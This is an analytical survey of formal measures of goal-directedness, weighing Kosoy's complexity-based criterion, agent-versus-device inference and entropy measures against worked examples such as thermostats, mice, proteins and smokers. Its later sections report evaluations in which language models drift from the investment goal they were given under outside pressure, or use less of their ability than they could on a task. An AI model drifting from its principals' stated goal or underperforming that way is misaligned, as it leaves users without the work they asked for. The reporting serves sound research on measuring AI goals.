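Before ADAM, Kosoy proposed a definition of goal-directed intelligence whose complexity measure, C, counts computation as well as program length. Kosoy models a policy as a circuit built by a program. At each step, the circuit takes the latest input and its internal state and produces an action and a new state. C combines the program's length, the time and memory the program needs to build the circuit, the circuit's size, and the memory the circuit uses. For a trained network, building the circuit means training it, so C includes the time and memory used in training.

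Each of these five quantities has its own weight, and length has a weight of 1. Times are measured on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling adds the same amount to the total. Kosoy chose this scale because a brute-force search through all *n*-bit strings, which takes about 2^*n* steps, should add about as much as storing the right *n* bits.

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) gives a bound in which one bit of program length also corresponds to one doubling of time. A universal solver needs at most 2^ℓ times as long as the best specialised solver, where ℓ is the specialised solver's length in bits. If ℓ is 100, the factor is about 10^30. Counting one bit per doubling, the universal solver's extra time adds at most 100 bits, while not containing the specialised solver saves 100 bits. Experience can reduce the factor by making useful programs shorter to express. Reducing ℓ from 100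 to 60 would lower the bound on the universal solver's time by a factor of about a trillion.

C counts what it takes to state a goal and to work out how well a history meets it, but not what it takes to find a way to achieve it. Finding winning moves in Go is much harder than checking who won a finished game, so a policy can be far more complex than its goal even if a short program produces it. For a rough estimate, suppose memory use adds no bits and each doubling of total running time, including training, adds *p* bits. Suppose also that training takes 2^80 steps and that the three players in the table are the only ones that match the 2016 network.

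| | Length in bits | Doublings of running time | Cost at *p* = 0 | Cost at *p* = 1 | Cost at *p* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search every sequence | 4,000 | 1,195 | 4,000 | 5,195 | 123,500 |
| Train a network, then use it | 100,000 | 80 | 100,000 | 100,080 | 108,000 |
| Use a stored list of weights | 128,000,000 | 30 | 128,000,000 | 128,000,030 | 128,003,000 |
| Goal and opponents | 3,000 | 20 | 3,000 | 3,020 | 5,000 |
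| Score (cheapest player minus goal) | | | 1,000 | 2,175 | 103,000 |

At *p* = 1, exhaustive search still matches the network using the fewest bits, although no physical computer could finish it. The logarithm turns 10^360 steps into a penalty of only 1,195 bits. Training takes fewer bits than searching once *p* is above about 86, and most of the network's score then comes from the length of the training program.

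Kosoy leaves open how large the penalties on computation should be. She thinks that raising them can lower a score by at most a constant, so an agent that is impressive under small penalties remains impressive under large ones. But raising them can also increase a score that ought to stay low. If matching a thermostat takes twice as many steps as evaluating its goal, the thermostat gains 100 bits at *p* = 100, which is a lot for a thermostat but very little next to 103,000.

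Kosoy would now prefer to base the measure on a "frugal" prior, built from descriptions of worlds in which planning is computationally feasible. This work is unfinished. *Theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on LTA*, a project proposal on the charitable funding site Manifund, builds on her frugal languages, and its central question is still whether there is a more informative measure of simplicity than Kolmogorov complexity.

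A frugal prior might also fail to exclude the short optimiser. In one of the languages Kosoy is considering, a program can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the world's description. If planning in a 10,000-bit world takes 10,000³ steps, that is only about 40 doublings. The planning program would then be short and have only a small running-time penalty, so at *p* = 1 no agent in that world could score much more than the planner's length. One could reply that an agent deserves little credit for planning well where planning is easy.

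### Devices that contain a planner

The method of Orseau and colleagues has a similar problem. A universal prior over devices includes programs that plan, and the length of such a program limits how far the odds can favour an agent. Their speed prior, which penalises devices for computing time, weakens this limit. But the method does not penalise the agent description for working out which action is best.

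Suppose we divide a device's weight by the number of steps it needs to reproduce the behaviour, and the thermostat's rule needs eight steps an hour. The rule and the goal are 3 bits each, so the odds in favour of an agent are 80 to 1 after ten hours and 8,000 to 1 after a thousand, and a light switch would get the same odds.

As a correction, Orseau and colleagues propose lowering the weight of an ℓ-bit goal from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ, which divides the thermostat's odds by eight. The odds are still 10 to 1 after ten hours and 1,000 to 1 after 1,000 hours, because the penalty on the goal is fixed while the thermostat's running time keeps growing.

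With these invented lengths, the corrected method classes a thermostat as an agent and a perfect Go player as a device. The correction counts the Go player's goal as 6,000 bits instead of 3,000, while describing the player as a device that searches exhaustively takes only about 5,195 bits, including its running time. The odds are therefore about 2^805 to one that the player is a device. The method classes any exhaustive searcher as a device if its goal takes more bits than its planning instructions and running time combined, which here total 2,195. Orseau and colleagues offered the correction only as an example, and their gridworld experiments used simpler priors that don't need it.

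AlphaGo's policy network does better, because a device description has to reproduce the moves the network actually made. Suppose the network plays the best move half the time, and the goal doesn't help predict which of the other 249 moves it plays otherwise. Recording a move then takes about 5 bits with the goal and 8 without it, so even if the goal itself adds 6,000 bits, the description that includes it is shorter after 2,000 moves.

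The list of weights predicts every move, including the mistakes, if the network always plays the move it rates most likely. But the list takes 128 million bits to write down, so it becomes a better explanation than the goal only after about 26 million moves. An observer who watched for that long would class the network as a device.

### Does a folding protein have a goal?

Penalizing computation raises the score of anything that solves a hard problem, including some things that are not agents by ordinary standards. A protein, for example, is a chain of amino acids that folds into a low-energy state. Finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is very hard, even in simplified models. If each unit of a 100-unit chain can take three positions, there are 3^100 possible shapes, or about 2^158. The goal "reach low energy" is much simpler to state than to achieve, so Kosoy's measure C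 might lead us to ascribe it to the protein. This is an inference from her definition, and she doesn't discuss the case.

Finzi and colleagues give part of the reasoning, though they aren't concerned with goals. They note that two mixing fluids can behave in extremely complex ways, but that a simple description could reproduce the process exactly, given unlimited computation and suitable starting data. Many complex objects stop being complex when computation is unlimited. This keeps the scores of passive matter low under Kolmogorov complexity, but they may no longer stay low under a measure that penalizes computation.

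A single protein still scores badly, because a rival can store its final shape in about 158 bits, which is probably less than it takes to state the physics behind the goal. But suppose the system is a flask of water into which we can drop any chain of 100 amino acids. There are 20^100 such chains, too many for any rival to store all their final shapes. If stating the physics takes 2,000 bits and evaluating a shape's energy takes 2^20 steps, then at *p* = 100 the goal takes 4,000 bits, 2,000 for the physics and 2,000 for the computation.

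A rival can simulate the flask instead of searching all the shapes. If folding takes one second and the simulation uses a million operations for each femtosecond step, it needs 10^21 operations, or about 70 doublings. With 200 bits of instructions, the simulation's total is 2,000 + 200 + 7,000 = 9,200 bits. If no rival with a lower total does as well, the flask scores 9,200 − 4,000 = 5,200, compared with 200 when computation adds no bits. This score may be too high, because many chains get stuck in tangled shapes, and a quick approximate method might match the flask's average result with fewer bits.

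The device-versus-agent method also misjudges the flask. At one bit per doubling, the penalty is 2,270 bits for the simulation as a device and 2,000 for the goal, so the odds are 2^270 to one in favour of an agent. Doubling the goal's penalty to 4,000 bits reverses the verdict. This correction gives a sensible answer for the flask, though not for the perfect Go player. Recording the chain's intermediate shapes would be a better remedy, although ADAM can't use this evidence. As with the falling stone, the whole path can be predicted from the physics but not from the goal.

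ADAM could instead require a minimum score. The logarithm helps because even a flask that took a thousand years to settle would gain only about 35 doublings, or 3,500 bits. A minimum of 10,000 bits would exclude both flasks and keep the Go network. But it would also exclude the adaptive heating controller and any other agent whose skill is easy to reproduce.

Levine thinks it is right to deny that calculators and compilers have goals, but a calculator that factorises 200-digit numbers would be harder to exclude. Checking two factors takes one multiplication, while finding them takes a great deal of work by any known method. Suppose the shortest and fastest factorising program, by combined score, takes 20,000 bits and 2^60 steps, and the goal of displaying the factors takes 100 bits and 2^16 steps. At *p* = 100, the calculator scores 26,000 − 1,700 = 24,300, well above the minimum.

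## How do the criteria treat behaviour that is noisy, changes goal or is only partly purposeful?

The factorising calculator displays the right factors every time, but most systems that people credit with goals are less reliable. A hungry mouse sometimes turns the wrong way, and someone walking to the bank may change their mind and go for coffee. A criterion for ascribing goals therefore needs to distinguish a system that pursues a goal badly from one that has no goal.

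### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested their device-versus-agent method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small maze containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. The four candidate goals, one for each balloon, each have a prior weight of 1/4. The agent hypothesis assumes that the triangle knows the maze and follows a shortest route to its balloon, apart from mistakes at an unknown rate ε, the error parameter.

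A device reacts only to what is in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing or one of the four balloons) and to its own last move, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 situations. A rule lists one move for each situation, so there are 4^24 possible rules, about 280 trillion. The observer learns the rule by watching. In a new situation, every move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has been in the same situation *n* times and always made the same move, the probability that it will make that move again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 4).

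Suppose the triangle keeps going round a small square in open space, so that it meets only four situations. In 25 steps it meets three of them six times and the fourth seven times, and multiplying the probabilities of its moves gives about 1 in 71 million. The negative natural logarithm of this is 18.1. Orseau and colleagues report their results in this form, and a lower figure means a hypothesis predicted the moves better.

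| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |
| Changes balloons on the way, if an agent must keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 |
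| Changes balloons on the way, if an agent may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 |

For the trip to the magenta balloon, the two figures differ by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so the moves are e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable if the triangle is an agent as if it is not. Since the prior odds are even, the probability that it is an agent is 940/941, or about 0.999.

The roundabout trip to the blue balloon gives even higher odds that the triangle is an agent, about 98,000 to 1. If every move takes the triangle either one step closer to the balloon or one step farther away, it made 51 good moves and 15 bad ones, so it erred 23% of the time. The odds are high despite these errors because a long trajectory gives the observer more moves to judge by, and the device hypothesis predicts these moves only a little better than chance. The probability that a system is an agent reflects how much evidence there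 is for a goal, not how well the system pursues it.

Chance would score 138.6 on the random moves, and both hypotheses do worse because each includes random movement as a special case but spreads its probability over many other possibilities. The device hypothesis happens to lose slightly less from this, so the probability of "device" comes out at 0.92, but that is a poor reason to call the triangle a device.

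The wall-following result is also less informative than it looks. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but they didn't include this goal among the candidates. The figures therefore show only that the triangle isn't heading for a balloon.

These experiments barely test simplicity. Orseau and colleagues picked four goals by hand, none of them contrived, and weighted them equally, so each adds the same 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) to the agent's figure, however long the goal is. The agent hypothesis also includes a complete map and planning that carries no penalty, while a device gets input from only one cell. A device with a slightly longer memory might have explained the trip to the magenta balloon just as well. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves, so we can compare the verdicts only with how the trajectories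 look to us.

### Changing balloons

In the last two rows of the table, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns back before reaching it and goes to the green one. If we assume it had a single goal throughout, many of its moves were mistakes, and the odds are about a trillion to one that it is a device. Orseau and colleagues then allow the goal to change by adding a switching prior, in which the agent picks a goal afresh after step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1) and otherwise keeps the one it has. With this prior, the same moves give odds of about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent.

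Allowing for changes of goal makes little difference if none happens. The chance of never picking afresh in 60 steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 60/61 = 1/61, which adds at most 4.1 to the agent's figure. A change at step 30 divides the probability by another 30, and by 4 because the observer also has to guess the new balloon, which adds 4.8. Each move that the new goal predicts with certainty takes off 1.4 if it would otherwise be a guess among four. Four such moves take off more than the change added.

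Without a penalty of this kind, an observer could explain any walk by supposing that the triangle wanted a different balloon at every step, much as a contrived utility function can explain any behaviour. The penalty stops a triangle that changes goal every second step from looking like an agent. The exact penalty is rather arbitrary, though. It grows with *t*, so the same change of goal counts more heavily against an agent that the observer has watched for longer.

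In ADAM, a utility function covers whole histories, so no switching prior is needed. "Go for the magenta balloon until step 20, then the green one" is a single goal that takes a few more bits to state than "go for the green balloon".

Random errors lower ADAM scores in jumps. The adaptive heating controller gets 99.9 comfortable readings in 100 hours on average and scores 5 bits, while the plain thermostat gets 90 and scores 0. If a loose connection spoils 5% of the adaptive controller's hours at random, it gets about 94.9 comfortable readings. That is still more than the thermostat gets, so the score stays at 5 as long as no other short policy does as well. If the fault spoils 10% of the hours, the controller gets only 89.9. The 3-bit thermostat then does better, and the controller's score under the comfort goal drops to 0.

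### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* handles errors more smoothly. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better a goal predicts behaviour than uniform choice does. To predict behaviour from a goal, an observer also has to know how good the system is at achieving it. So for each level of expected utility that the system could reach, the measure takes the most random policy that reaches that level, then uses whichever of these policies predicts the system's behaviour best.

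For a single choice, these policies give each option a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches 1. Suppose a mouse gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which makes the odds 2 to 1/2, or 80 to 20. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19 nats (0.28 bits). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats.

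Letting β vary also means the units of utility don't matter. If we fixed β at 1, the second mouse would look more goal-directed when we gave the cheese a utility of 2 instead of 1.

All policies achieve the same utility under a constant utility function, and the most random of them is uniform choice itself, so the score is zero whatever the system does. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse on a grid where every route ends in the same black hole. The score is again zero if utility depends only on the ending, but it may be nonzero if utility also depends on the squares along the way.

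β can also be negative, which is why the measure treats reliable failure like reliable success. A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 20% of the time fits β = −ln 2 and also gets 0.19, since consistently missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently finding it. ADAM would give the cheese-avoiding mouse almost no credit for the goal of getting cheese, since nearly any policy does as well. It would have to find the opposite goal and charge for stating it.

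Maximum entropy goal-directedness has no penalty for length, so it has to exclude contrived goals by limiting what a goal can refer to. For example, a goal may refer to the squares a mouse visits but not the moves it makes. If goals could refer to the moves, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would therefore tell us little.

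### Falling off a cliff

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, the wind has a 30% chance of blowing the agent one square farther up than its move would take it. The reward is 10 at the goal, −10 on a cliff square and −1 on any other square.

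The first experiment used a policy that makes the best move except for a share ε of random errors. It scored the policy for CliffWorld's own goal and for the best-fitting goal a small neural network could find.

| Error rate ε | Score for CliffWorld's goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

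Both scores fall towards zero as errors increase, as they should. But with one error in ten, the policy scores only 2.4 for the goal it was built to pursue and more than ten times that for another goal. In a second experiment, policies without errors scored between 16.8 and 37.8 for their own goals.

A likely reason is that the measure assumes serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas this policy steps off a cliff as readily as it takes a harmless detour. Suppose an agent faces two kinds of choice equally often. The wrong option is worse than the right one by 1 in the first kind and by 10 in the second, and the agent picks it 10% of the time in both. No single β fits this behaviour, and the closest one predicts errors 43% of the time in the first kind and 7% in the second. A goal that treated the two mistakes as equally bad would fit perfectly. So the goal that best fits a clumsy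 agent may give too little weight to avoiding cliffs, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't mind falling.

*Agents and Devices* has the opposite bias, because ε is the same for all mistakes. A chess player who sometimes loses a pawn but never a queen would fit β better than ε.

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) defines a policy's incoherence as how far it diverges from a policy that favours actions according to their value, where that value depends on how the original policy will behave later. By this standard, the CliffWorld policy seems incoherent even apart from its random errors, because it plans each step as if it would never stumble afterwards, while an agent that knew it was clumsy would keep away from the edge. Repeatedly replacing a policy with the one derived from its own values produces a coherent policy in at most as many rounds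 as there are steps.

The second CliffWorld experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four. The best policy's score for its own goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. A larger target is generally easier to hit by accident, so hitting it is weaker evidence of a goal. But the score for the best goal found stayed between 32 and 36 throughout, because the best policy always heads for the nearest part of the target, which "reach the near squares" explains better than "reach any of the four squares".

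Rajcic and Søgaard raise this as a general problem, asking how to tell whether a tennis player wants to win a match or to win it by a certain margin. A penalty for length would favour the broader goal but wouldn't change the result here. With four squares, the narrower goal scores 16.5 higher, and specifying which squares it covers should take only a few bits.

### Unable or unwilling?

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may be doing its best with a poor sense of smell, or it may have an excellent nose and not care much. None of the scores so far can tell these apart. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them by measuring how far a system uses the abilities it has:

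goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

Suppose a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and it can measure the blocks only with a noisy ruler. Random pairs make towers that average 15 cm. We test how accurately the model estimates heights when that is its whole task, and calculate from the result that it could average 18 cm. If it averages 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring allows.

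Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. None appeared fully goal-directed on the tower task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task than when they were the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included the statement that it should probably measure each block several times, but it moved on after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests that the measure of goal-directedness reflects something about the models themselves.

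Everitt and colleagues measure only how far the models pursue the goal in the prompt, and they acknowledge that developers may also have trained the models to be brief. If so, a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing two goals fairly well instead of one goal half-heartedly. Their method also treats a model's results on short tasks as the limit of its ability, which assumes that the model tries its hardest on those tasks.

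A system may also make mistakes because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk to a goal square in mazes of different sizes. It made the best move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% on 15-by-15 grids. They trained a smaller network to reconstruct the model's picture of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if that picture had been accurate.

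Some of these matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them are equally good. The reconstruction also identifies only about 70% of the cells correctly, and overall it predicts the model's moves less well than the real maze does. Still, the result shows that a single error rate can be misleading, because a model that takes the best route through the wrong maze is pursuing its goal. ADAM could in principle represent this by including the wrong maze in the prior and penalising it.

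Arghal and colleagues also found a different kind of mistake when they put a useless key in the maze. The model picked up the key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect that it had learned from games that keys are worth having. An observer who knew only about the goal square would treat these wrong moves as noise, although most of them led towards the key.

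### Drifting between profits and emissions

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured how far language models depart from a goal over time. Each model managed a simulated investment fund and had to either maximise profits or minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails then pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. A model that put 80% of its budget into stocks that served its goal without this pressure, and 60% with it, had a drift score of 0.2. With an ordinary prompt, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift considerably.

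Newer models do much better on this test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest they tested. They then had the newer models take over a fund after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal, and showed them GPT-4o-mini's record. Several kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

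A model that keeps buying green stocks after a takeover might have adopted a new goal, or it might be continuing the pattern in the record. The second explanation is a very short device description, "do more of the same". Arike and colleagues found that drift goes together with a growing tendency to match patterns as the record gets longer, which gives the device description some support. On a simplicity-plus-performance criterion, a change of goal would have to explain something that "more of the same" doesn't, such as a model selling its old holdings to buy greener ones.

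Averages can also hide what individual runs look like. In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in a model's instructions with the emissions goal partway through. The models almost always followed one goal or the other completely. If half the runs follow each goal, the average portfolio is half green, even if no single run produces a half-green portfolio. In a different test, the models had to return to profit after a green phase. Several invested new money for profit but failed to sell their green stocks, so their portfolios were mixed even though the models seemed to have identified the right goal.

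### Scattered errors and steady ones

A system that fails to do what we want may be pursuing something else or nothing in particular. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) study this by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into bias, the error in its average answer, and variance, the scatter around that average. They define error-incoherence as variance's share of the total error. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0.

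Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the number of steps a model spent reasoning or acting, across the models they tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Model size had a mixed effect. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent on easy questions but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones. They conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will more likely resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

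Error-incoherence can rise simply because a model improves. Suppose a coding task has one test, which a model's program passes 70% of the time. The squared error averages 0.3, of which 0.09 is bias and 0.21 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.21/0.3, or 0.7. With a single pass-or-fail test, it always equals the pass rate. This doesn't explain the main finding, because Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same tasks. They found more incoherence in the longer ones, even though both did about equally well.

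A steady error isn't necessarily a sign of a goal either. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high has bias and no variance. A model that pursued one wrong goal in half its runs and the opposite goal in the rest would show a lot of variance, although each run was purposeful.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that a utility function fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. The largest models violated transitivity (by preferring A to B and B to C, but not A to C) less than 1% of the time. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) objects that the real test is whether the values extend to new cases, not whether they fit a fixed set of choices.

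It therefore uses ladders of options that increase by degrees, such as saving 10, 100 and 1,000 trees. Each rung is compared with the same 30 alternatives, and a model that values trees should prefer higher rungs to more of those alternatives. Results from 100 such ladders cast doubt on whether the models have coherent values. This objection fits with a penalty for length, because "more trees are better" is a short goal that covers every rung, while a separate number for each option is closer to a table of what the model happened to choose.

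### Three mice with the same score

Suppose three mice each choose 100 times between a path to some cheese and a path away from it, and each takes the cheese path 80 times. The first mouse errs at random. The second goes to the cheese the first 80 times, has had enough, and heads for its nest the last 20. The third likes cheese but turns away whenever it smells a cat.

All three mice score about 28 bits on maximum entropy goal-directedness for the goal of getting cheese. The error formula in *Agents and Devices* also scores them equally, because it depends on the number of good moves, not their timing. Under that formula, the goal predicts each mouse's choices about 24 bits better than a coin toss would.

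The mice's scores differ only when we try other goals. "Cheese, then the nest" predicts all of the second mouse's choices, which saves 100 bits compared with predicting them by coin toss. Stating when the change happened takes about 7 bits, and the second goal might take 10, which leaves 83. "Cheese, but not near a cat" also predicts all of the third mouse's choices, and if the exception takes 10 bits, that leaves 90. No short addition helps with the first mouse, so its saving stays at about 28 bits.

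An observer can use these better explanations only if they think of them and have recorded the right things. If nobody recorded the smell of the cat, the third mouse is hard to distinguish from the first. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a harder case, in which two mice compete for the same cheese and watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead its rival.

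## What do the criteria say humans want?

People systematically fall short of their aims. They put off saving, overlook things that matter to them and smoke after swearing to quit. Anyone who infers a person's goals from such behaviour has to decide which acts express a goal and which are mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation can't settle this, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

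### Splitting a person into a planner and a reward

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to every action in every situation. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows the person's complete policy and how the world works. The observer still has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy.

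Any reward function can fit a person's behavior, because for every reward and every policy there is some planner that turns the reward into the policy. A man who eats an apple every day may love apples and plan well, or hate them and plan terribly. Watching someone act in enough different surroundings removes many ambiguities about rewards, but it may not remove this one, since the planner can account for whatever the person does in all of them. The ambiguity also matters in practice, because whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function that fits the person makes the assistant's shortfall at least half the largest possible.

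Mindermann and Armstrong construct three very short pairs that explain nothing, so the shortest pair may not be the right one. The first combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the person's policy. The second combines the contrived reward for doing whatever the person does with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third reverses the sign of that reward, and its planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

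No pair can be much shorter than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. Each of these three pairs consists of the policy and a short wrapper, so all three are within a small constant of the minimum length.

The same trick reverses any sensible pair of planner and reward. Suppose a father wants his children to thrive and plans fairly well. We can also describe him as wanting them to suffer, with a planner that flips the sign of any reward before using it. He behaves identically under both descriptions, and the two sign changes take only a few bits. Flipping both signs again restores the original pair, so a language could just as easily make the second description the shorter one.

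Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the pair people would find reasonable is longer than the useless ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The policy contains those prices, but it doesn't specify how much of each price is a mistake. Judgements about mistakes vary between cultures and people. After hearing an argument, some people change their minds about which choice between gambles is rational. A reasonable pair therefore contains information about whoever is judging that the policy doesn't contain.

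Suppose the policy takes 1,000,000 bits, a wrapper takes 100 and the judgements about mistakes take 5,000. If we weight each pair by 2^−length, each useless pair is 2^4,900 times as probable as the reasonable one.

This part of the argument is a conjecture. Some general principle of rationality might pick out the reasonable pair in a few bits, though Mindermann and Armstrong regard the long failure to find one as evidence, but not proof, that none exists. The problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture and is troubling enough by itself. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people who agree about each other's mistakes must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

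### How ADAM treats the father

ADAM has a reward for performance and a penalty for the goal's complexity, but no separate term for a planner. Suppose the father's environment is fixed, his policy takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, and the shortest program that looks after the children equally well takes 200,000.

| What the father wants | Credit in bits | Length of the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
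| His children to thrive | 200,000 | 5,000 | 195,000 |
| To do exactly what he does | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | −100 |
| His children to suffer | 2 | 5,010 | −5,008 |
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The contrived goal scores about zero, as it does for any system. The sinister goal scores only 2 bits because the children would suffer more if their father did nothing.

Kosoy's claim that behaviour can reveal a utility function is therefore compatible with Mindermann and Armstrong's proof that simplicity alone is not enough, because ADAM also requires performance. But this requirement is itself a normative assumption in their sense, since the father's behaviour doesn't rule out that he is a hopelessly incompetent sadist. The assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want is easy to accept in his case, but much less safe where people fail.

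### Someone who wants to stop smoking

Kosoy doesn't discuss failed goals, so this example is an inference from her formula. Suppose a woman wants to stop smoking. She buys nicotine patches and promises her friends she will stop, but still smokes on most days. The score for the goal "smoke as little as possible" is the length of the shortest program that smokes no more than she does, minus the length of the goal. That program is "never smoke", which might take 2 bits. If the goal takes 10 bits, its score is −8, which is worse than having no goal. The score would be the same if she had quit, because "never smoke" would still be the shortest such program.

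One could reply that not smoking is only part of what she wants. Suppose her larger goal is to do well at work and with her family and friends, and she earns 90 points on it. A 50,000-bit program also earns 90 points, and a 45,000-bit program earns 85. Neither program smokes unless we add 2 bits telling it to. If the goal mentions smoking, complying with that part is worth up to 5 points. We assume for simplicity that she smokes enough to get either all 5 or none.

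| Goal | Her points | Shortest program that does as well | Length of the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do well | 90 | 50,000 | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| Do well and smoke | 95 | 50,002 | 3,010 | 46,992 |
| Do well and don't smoke | 90 | 45,000 | 3,010 | 41,990 |

Including the wish to stop lowers the score by 5,010 bits, because a less capable program can now make up the difference by not smoking. Including a wish to smoke lowers it by only 8 bits, a difference that a change of language could easily reverse. So under this criterion she is either indifferent to smoking or wants to smoke, and the goal she would state herself scores far below both. Mindermann and Armstrong similarly object to revealed preference, the economists' method of inferring preferences from choices, because people who fail to reach a goal they could have reached didn't necessarily want to fail.

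The patches don't raise the smoker's score, because no use of patches reduces smoking more than "never smoke" does. They would raise it under a method that predicts behaviour, such as that of Orseau and colleagues, because someone who wanted to smoke would be unlikely to buy them. But the cigarettes she smokes would then be evidence against a wish to stop, unless the observer also had a model of craving. Such a model is a planner, which the observer would have to justify.

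### A vow of silence

People can also succeed at a goal and get almost no credit for it. Suppose a monk keeps a vow of silence for forty years, often with great difficulty. The policy "say nothing" does equally well, so the vow gets about 2 bits of credit. If the vow takes 10 bits to state and silence doesn't interfere with his other goals, adding it to them lowers his score by about 8 bits. ADAM can't reliably distinguish him from a man who is silent because he has nothing to say.

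By contrast, a woman who keeps her grandmother's letters in a drawer may never touch them, but her complete policy includes carrying them out of a fire, refusing a collector's offer and tracking down a thief. Like the drug pump on standby, she could get a lot of credit without doing anything visible. The credit depends on how much skill the goal could require, which may have little to do with how much the person cares about it. This too is an inference from the formula.

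### Kosoy on whether humans have utility functions

Vanessa Kosoy often hears that humans have no utility function, or aren't coherent enough to count as agents. One of her answers is that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and change what they do when they learn about it, unless the matter is too minor to bother with. She takes this as a sign that irrationality isn't a basic fact about human preferences. (She also suspects that much of the research on irrationality doesn't replicate.) Her answer works well for a shopper who discovers that an irrelevant number has influenced a price, but less well for the smoker, who has known about her mistake for years.

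Kosoy also answers that anyone who asks whether an AI system is good or safe for us already treats us as having more or less well-defined values. She compares this idealisation to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can sensibly talk about even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

This is a good reason to keep asking what people want, but it doesn't show that the highest-scoring utility function is the answer. The sun's centre of mass is a useful idea because every sensible way of drawing the sun's edge puts the centre in nearly the same place. But whether to hide the smoker's cigarettes depends on which of two sensible interpretations of her we use.

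Kosoy also considers the possibility that a person consists of several agents, or has preferences that change over time. She accepts that this might require extending her framework, but suggests that the agents might behave as one through superrationality, in which each reasons that others like it will make the same choice.

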